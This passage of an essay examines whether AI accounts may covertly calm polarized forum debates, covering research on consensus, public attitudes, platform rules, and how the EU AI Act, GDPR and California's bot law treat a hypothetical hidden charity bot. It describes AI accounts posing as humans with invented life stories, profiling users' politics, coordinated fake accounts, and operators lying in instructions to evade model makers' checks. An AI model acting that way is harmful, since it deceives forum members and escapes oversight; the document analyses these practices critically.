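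Kreiss and McGregor's main example is Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence and racism that began in 2013. In the following years, white Democrats and white Republicans moved further apart on racial questions, largely because white Democrats became more sympathetic to Black Americans. By 2022, white Democrats supported government economic help for Black Americans as strongly as Black Americans did. Anyone who measured only the distance between the parties would record this change as harm, but Kreiss and McGregor consider it good for democracy. The timing alone can't show how much of the change the movement caused, but their point about measuring only that distance doesn't depend on the cause.

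They would defend some hostile feelings too, and ask whether it is really bad for citizens to dislike a party that acts illiberally.

Their objection is hard to turn into a rule an operator could follow. To exempt just causes from calming, someone has to decide which causes are just, and both camps in the immigration thread think theirs is. One camp would say that a family facing deportation has far more at stake than a neighbour facing higher rent, and the other would say that failing to enforce the law is unfair to everyone who obeyed it. But an operator who treats the camps as equals is also making a judgement, and should have to defend it. Kreiss and McGregor are most convincing about cases where one side rejects equal rights or election results, because they judge both sides by the standards of liberal democracy. People can disagree about how many asylum seekers to admit without rejecting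 those standards.

### Agreeing too soon

Mill's concern about suppressed opinions has a mathematical counterpart. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that a group of sensible people can settle on the wrong answer because they share information too freely.

In his example, four medical researchers compare an old treatment, which everyone understands well, with a new one that is in fact better. Each researcher works on whichever treatment seems more likely to be the better one, so at first only C and D test the new treatment. By bad luck, both get discouraging results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Everyone hears about both results and updates as follows:

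new odds = old odds × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)

| Researcher | Probability that the new treatment is better, before | After hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

All four now favour the old treatment. Nobody will test the new one again, and testing the old one gives no information about the new one, so the mistake is permanent. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had known only her own result, she would still have put the probability that the new treatment is better at about 0.56 and tested it again, which might have corrected the error.

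Zollman then simulated larger groups. When each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, the group found the better treatment more often than when everyone saw all the results, but it took longer.

This is an argument against agreeing early on hard questions, not for permanent disagreement. Zollman's review of later models in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) concludes that a variety of approaches helps with difficult problems but has little benefit for easy ones. In several experiments, groups sometimes solved problems better when their members saw less of each other's work. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many successful methods work by preserving different solutions while a group moves toward consensus. But in the two models in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (Zollman, 2012),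 more contact sometimes brings a group closer to both agreement and the truth.

The medical example fits local governments better than forum members, most of whom don't test policies. If several towns tried a new way of housing asylum seekers and the first two had a bad year, an AI that quickly united public opinion against the scheme could end trials that might have shown it works.

A forum is more like another case in Zollman's review, an information cascade. People take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the first person has announced "red". That person must have drawn at least two reds, so your draws combined include at least as many reds as blues. After two more people say "red", you will probably say it too, and so will everyone after you, even if most of the marbles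 are blue. An AI account that spoke first without drawing any marbles could start the same cascade if the others took it for an ordinary player.

### The midpoint as a target

Operators who don't want to take sides may aim for the middle of the scale. In Walter's experiment on Ukraine, the middle meant keeping American support at its current level, which is itself a policy. That policy also changes whenever the level of support does. If the government cut support in half, a chatbot with the same instructions would start recommending the lower level, which it had argued against the month before.

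Rewording the scale can also move the middle. Suppose a country admits 50,000 asylum seekers a year, and one member of the thread thinks that is about right. Three scales from 1 to 7 would classify this person differently:

| Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 | Meaning of 4 | This person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than now | Far more than now | 50,000 | 4 |
| None | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
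| None | 60,000 | 30,000 | 6 |

A chatbot told to bring everyone to 4 would leave this person alone on the first scale, argue for admitting more asylum seekers on the second and argue for admitting fewer on the third. The operator could use the forum's average opinion as the target instead, but then either camp could move the target by recruiting more members.

Good discussion can also lead people away from the centre. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a citizens' jury on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. The five options ranged from sealing the road with bitumen to closing it. At the start, the middle option, stabilizing the road's steep slopes, would have beaten every other option in a head-to-head vote. By the end, seven of the twelve jurors wanted to close the road. They had come to doubt that the road did much for the local community and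 to find it more credible that any open road would encourage damaging development. We can't tell from twelve people how often this happens, but an AI told to promote the middle option would have worked against what these jurors learned.

On questions of fact, the middle can be wrong. Suppose half the people in a thread correctly believe that a hostel houses 40 asylum seekers, and the other half believe it houses 400. If everyone comes to agree on 220, polarization falls to zero, but the average error is still 180 people, and nobody has the right number any more.

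A compromise may still be the best policy available, and many good laws are compromises. Arguments for a compromise should be based on the effects it would have, and an operator can make those arguments openly.

### Less demanding aims

An operator could try to reduce hostility without changing opinions, much as Argyle and colleagues' rewording assistant did. The operator would then not need to choose an opinion to steer people toward. To meet Young's objection, the operator should focus on insults and threats while allowing anger about real grievances.

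A second possible aim is to widen the range of arguments. Vuk and colleagues' bot did this best as a visible moderator. Mill would probably have approved, and new arguments might interrupt a cascade. The operator should publish the list of arguments so that members can see what is missing.

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose a third aim, meta-consensus, in which people still disagree but agree on what the disagreement is about and which positions deserve a hearing.

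| Level | Ordinary consensus | Meta-consensus | Possible example from the immigration thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | The same values should come first | The disputed values are legitimate | Fairness to residents and safety for refugees both matter |
| Beliefs | A policy would have certain effects | The disputed beliefs are credible | New arrivals might raise rents, and evidence could show how much |
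| Preferences | One policy is best | These are the choices | The main question is how quickly to decide claims |

One example is a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado, held soon after a fight in the state over gay rights. A mediator brought together 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against legal protection for gay people. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the Christians insisted that it was a moral one. Neither side converted the other, but the two sides eventually agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". They then accepted both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, although each side still objected to one of these.

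The participants reached agreement without necessarily coming to like each other. Afterward, an argument about whether being gay was a choice threatened to escalate, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home. A feeling thermometer might not have registered their agreement at all.

Meta-consensus has its own risks. Some positions don't deserve a hearing, and Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that accepting racist values as legitimate could have weakened campaigns against discrimination. Someone can also manipulate what people think a dispute is about. When Australia debated becoming a republic, opponents of the proposed model called it a "politician's republic", and opinion divided over whether the plan was elitist. After a deliberative poll, participants divided mainly over whether Australia should be a republic or a monarchy. An AI that defines a dispute for a forum therefore needs to let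 members challenge its definition.

None of these three aims requires moving opinion toward a hidden target. Meta-consensus would be especially hard to achieve in secret, because people have to knowingly recognize their opponents' values, as the Colorado participants did in writing. Secrecy is more useful for moving people toward a particular position, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. An operator who wants the thread to support a certain asylum policy can still argue for it openly, like any other campaigner.

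## What the public, the platforms and the law accept

Many forum members have views about who may experiment on them without asking, and platforms and legislatures have turned some of these views into rules. They wrote those rules mostly with spammers, fraudsters and foreign propagandists in mind, so it isn't obvious how the rules apply to a covert AI account whose only purpose is to get people to argue more calmly.

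### What people say they accept

Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Towards Social Media Field Experiments*, surveyed 499 Americans who regularly used Facebook, X or Reddit. Two thirds (66.3%) thought academics had used fake accounts in experiments. Participants then read descriptions of four real experiments and rated each from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). One was Hangartner and colleagues' experiment, which sent empathetic replies to people who had posted xenophobic tweets and had not agreed to take part. On average, participants found the experiments somewhat acceptable.

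The survey also asked how important nine features of a study were "for determining your level of concern". People cared most about whether participants knew of the study, which 38.3% called extremely important, compared with 11.2% for how long data collection lasted. They cared less about whether the treatment changed anyone's behaviour, or whether a researcher or an automated account delivered it.

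Respondents put awareness first when asked about principles, but they mostly tolerated actual studies, including one that kept its subjects unaware. The researchers who ran those studies had approved the survey's descriptions of them, which may have made respondents more tolerant. The survey also appeared before the Zurich experiment became public, when an "automated account" usually meant one that sent a message somebody had written in advance, rather than an AI that could invent a history of abuse and discuss it for an hour.

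Liberals rated the experiments 0.37 points more acceptable than conservatives did. The sample contained about twice as many liberals as conservatives, and Straub and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the difference holds up, discovering that an account meant to calm discussion was a covert AI might anger one side more than the other, which could work against the aim of bringing them together.

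A Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025 was more directly about AI. In it, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos or text came from AI or from people, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could. That is strong support for labels in general, but neither survey described a hidden AI that calms political arguments. People might be more or less forgiving if they knew its purpose.

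Surveys like these can refute an operator's claim that nobody would mind. They also weaken arguments from hypothetical consent, since it is hard to maintain that people would agree to something when most of them say they wouldn't. They can't supply actual permission, as the respondents aren't the forum's members and can't consent for them. Disapproval also doesn't prove that a practice is wrong, because some people would object to any AI in a discussion, even if it were disclosed.

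What people say also differs from what they do. After Facebook altered users' feeds in an experiment on emotions, 66% of respondents to a 2014 Guardian reader poll said they were considering closing their accounts, but Facebook kept growing. The respondents chose to take part and were probably angrier than most, but staying on a site is also weak evidence of approval when all of a user's friends are there.

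Straub and Burton (2025) argue in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* that users should help govern such experiments, alongside researchers and platforms. For a forum, involving users would be more informative than a national poll, because the people deciding would be the ones the AI accounts talk to.

### What platforms and model makers forbid

Reddit's sitewide rules require users to post authentic content and forbid them from manipulating content or misleadingly impersonating a person or organization. The rules don't ban AI-written comments as such, but individual forums can be stricter, as r/ChangeMyView was. An AI account posing as an invented nurse doesn't impersonate an actual nurse, so a covert AI account would most clearly break the rules in a forum that has its own rule about AI.

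After the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced in May 2025 that the company would use outside services to check that users were human, without learning their names. In March 2026 he said that Reddit would label permitted automated accounts and ask accounts that behaved suspiciously to confirm that a person was behind them, a check that most users would never face.

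Such a check shows that a person controls the account, but that person could still let a language model write all the comments. Schroeder and colleagues add that verified accounts can be hijacked, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that millions of people have no formal identity documents.

Meta's rules deal with coordination more directly. The company defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a joint effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts play a central part. The definition has no exception for good goals, so three fake accounts that pose as members of different camps to build support for a compromise would fit it about as well as three that stir up hatred.

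An operator must also follow the terms set by the language model's maker. The Zurich accounts ran partly on Llama 3.1, whose terms forbid presenting its output as human-made, and on Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, forbade using it to convince people that they were talking with a human. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 bans deceit and impersonation, along with political campaigning and lobbying. These bans apply whether or not the deception does harm.

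They are hard to enforce, though. A model maker sees the instructions and the output but not the forum, and an operator can lie in the instructions, as the Zurich researchers did about consent. If the operator runs an open model privately, its maker can't see the instructions or the output either.

### A test case

Suppose a small German charity runs the account in the immigration thread, using a system it built itself on a commercial language model. The charity sells nothing, supports no party and wants only a calmer discussion. The account posts automatically, with no AI label, on a large forum with members in Europe and California. The system uses people's earlier posts to work out which side they are on and choose which points to concede to each person.

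The EU's AI Act applies to this case in two ways. Article 5, which bans certain manipulative uses of AI, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Article 50, which requires disclosure, has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

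### The ban on manipulation

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divides the ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
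4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The charity meets the first condition. If its account claims to be a nurse who waited four years for asylum, the charity probably meets the second too, since deceptive techniques include presenting false information to influence people. If the account posts only true arguments and no personal details, it is less clear whether the charity meets the second condition.

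The third condition is harder to judge. Under the guidelines, effects on opinions and beliefs count, and the technique need only be capable of causing the distortion. But the effect must be substantial and go beyond ordinary persuasion, and a shift as small as the one in Kalla and colleagues' eight-week experiment would be hard to describe that way.

The ban almost certainly doesn't cover the charity, because the fourth condition, significant harm, isn't met. The guidelines discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, whose significance depends on factors such as severity, scale, duration and the vulnerability of those affected. Being deceived is not on the list, although the stated purpose of the ban is to protect people's autonomy. The guidelines mention wider harm to society only as something that can make one of the listed harms worse. A person who accepts faster asylum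 decisions because of a fake nurse has suffered none of the listed harms. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission considers even subliminal nudges toward healthy choices unlikely to cause significant harm.

The charity is protected by the lack of harm rather than by its good intentions, because the ban doesn't require anyone to intend harm. If the same account falsely assured members of a thread that contaminated drinking water was safe, and some drank it and fell seriously ill, all four conditions could hold. The fine can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

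### The duty to disclose

Article 50(1) applies whether or not an AI system causes harm. It requires providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and release it or put it into service under their own name, to design it so that people know they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lists bots on social networks among the systems covered. An organization that builds a system for its own use counts as a provider, so the charity's hidden account breaks this rule even if it does good.

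The charity might reply that it never used its own name, because the account was secret. It would be strange if an organization could avoid a duty to disclose by hiding its identity, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

They don't accept a sentence in the terms of service, a vague word like "assistant" or a general notice that a site's services use AI as disclosure. A forum could announce that some of its accounts are AIs, much as the public knows that some police cars are unmarked. That notice might pass the publicity test, but it would probably fail Article 50 because it doesn't identify the AI accounts.

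For AI agents, the guidelines also call for disclosure of the person or organization the agent acts for. That would cover two of the four things an operator can hide, the use of AI and the operator's identity, but not the aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's labelled chatbot could comply with Article 50(1) even if its instructions were kept secret.

People who read the thread without replying aren't interacting with the AI, but Article 50(4) gives them some protection. Anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label it. Under the guidelines, this covers opinions as well as facts, so the rule would apply to a comment on rents and asylum claims if the forum is open to a fairly large public. It probably wouldn't apply to "Let's all take a breath", because short texts that convey no real knowledge or opinion are excluded.

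Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower limit applies. Anyone can complain to the authorities, but people rarely complain about an account they believe is human.

### Ways around the label

Text needs no label under Article 50(4) if a human has reviewed it and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. The charity could try to use this exception, but somebody with relevant knowledge would have to examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval isn't enough, and a reviewer who checked the facts could hardly approve the nurse's story. An operator that qualifies for the exception can leave its use of AI undisclosed, but according to the European Commission, the public should still be able to find the name and contact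 details of whoever is responsible.

The editorial exception in Article 50(4) doesn't cancel the duty in Article 50(1) to disclose an AI that talks directly with people. To avoid that duty as well, a human would have to conduct the conversation, properly reviewing and sending each comment. A member of the charity's staff could therefore draft honest comments with AI, check them and post them without a label, if the charity was publicly named as responsible. The account would then be much closer to a person using a writing assistant than to a covert bot.

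Other exceptions depend on who runs the account:

- **Private individuals.** The duties of people who merely use an AI system don't apply to purely personal, non-professional activity. Conventus Law reports that an earlier draft of the guidelines limited this exemption where the activity affects public debate, and gave the example of a fake video of a mayor that someone shares to criticize policy. The final text has no such limit. A hobbyist who posts AI-written comments on immigration may therefore need no label, although the company behind an AI agent still has to design it to disclose itself.
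- **Researchers.** The Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The guidelines' example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment with unlabelled accounts on a consenting forum could use this exclusion, and perhaps even one like the Zurich team's could. Research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

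It is unclear how far the research exclusion extends. A separate exclusion for testing before a product's release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company that used a live forum to test a planned service for calming discussions might not be exempt, even if it called the test research.

### Profiling political views

The charity's profiling may also breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Commission stresses that the AI Act leaves the GDPR untouched, so a use that the Act permits can still be unlawful. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice has held that this covers data from which someone could indirectly infer sensitive facts. The GDPR still applies to data under a username if the username can be linked to a person.

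One exception is explicit consent, which a secret account can't obtain. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. If a member writes in the thread that the country should admit fewer asylum seekers, the charity can reasonably argue that it may process that comment to answer it. It has a much weaker argument for combining a hundred old posts about rent, church and football to guess how the member votes. The court has interpreted the exception narrowly. In a case about Facebook, it held that a man's public statement about his sexual orientation didn't permit the company to process other data about his orientation.

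A further exception allows some research if it has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards, but a permanent calming service isn't research. Even where an exception applies, the charity needs a general legal ground for the processing and normally has to tell people about it. The GDPR also applies to operators outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it.

So the charity's secret profiling is probably unlawful even if the account is labeled as AI. Judging by the Zurich results, an operator might lose little effectiveness by giving up the profiling.

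### California's bot law

California passed its bot law in 2018, after the revelations about Russian accounts in the 2016 election. The law prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. It applies only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

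The charity sells nothing and isn't trying to influence a vote, so its account is lawful under this statute even when it denies being an AI. That could change if the state were about to vote on a measure about immigrants and the account urged people to support a compromise on it. A prosecutor would still have to show that the charity intended to influence votes and knowingly deceived people about the content of the posts, not only about who wrote them. The law covers only accounts whose posts are all or nearly all automated.

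### When the operator is a government

An interior ministry that ran the same account would have no general exemption from the AI Act, because the duties in Article 50 also apply to public authorities that provide or use AI systems. But the Act exempts systems that the law authorizes for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, and the European Commission gives an AI undercover agent as an example. Authorities other than the police can also rely on this exemption if the authorizing law protects the rights of others.

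Calming a heated debate about asylum is not crime prevention. A ministry might claim it was preventing incitement to violence, and it might be right if a crowd was gathering outside a hostel. But the crime-prevention exemption depends on what the system is doing at the time, so it would not cover the same account when it went back to discussing rents the next week. Uses solely for national security fall outside the Act, and outsiders may find it hard to check whether a government is using that label honestly.

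Penalties for public bodies are also weaker. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. EU institutions can be fined at most €750,000 for breaking the disclosure rules.

US spending laws have long barred federal agencies from using public money for covert propaganda. In 2015 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule by using a service called Thunderclap to have hundreds of supporters post the same message about clean water at once. The supporters were real and had agreed to share the message, but it still counted as covert propaganda because people who saw the posts couldn't tell that the agency had written it.

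### Many accounts with one operator

In a second version of the case, the charity labels its account as an AI, stops profiling and adds 49 more labelled accounts, all of which praise the six-month deadline for asylum decisions. The table shows how the wording of each rule applies to both versions, though a court could decide differently.

| Rule | What it covers | One hidden account | Fifty labelled accounts |
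|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI that interacts directly with people | Unlawful | Lawful, but each account should name its operator |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | AI text that informs the public | Unlawful | Lawful |
| GDPR | Data revealing political opinions | Probably unlawful, because of the profiling | Depends on what data they use |
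| California's bot law | Deception to sell something or influence a vote | Lawful | Lawful |

None of these rules mentions coordination. Each concerns what one system does to the people who encounter it, whereas the deception here lies in the number of accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer, since it requires the largest platforms, though not the charity, to assess and reduce risks from the inauthentic or automated use of their services. Schroeder and colleagues would also regulate the companies that sell fake engagement and coordinated influence campaigns, but that wouldn't affect an operator who builds its own accounts.

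The most useful provision may be the Commission's view that agents should disclose whom they act for. If all fifty accounts displayed the charity's name beside their comments, readers could see that the praise came from one source. But that view appears in non-binding guidance, and the Act itself requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI.
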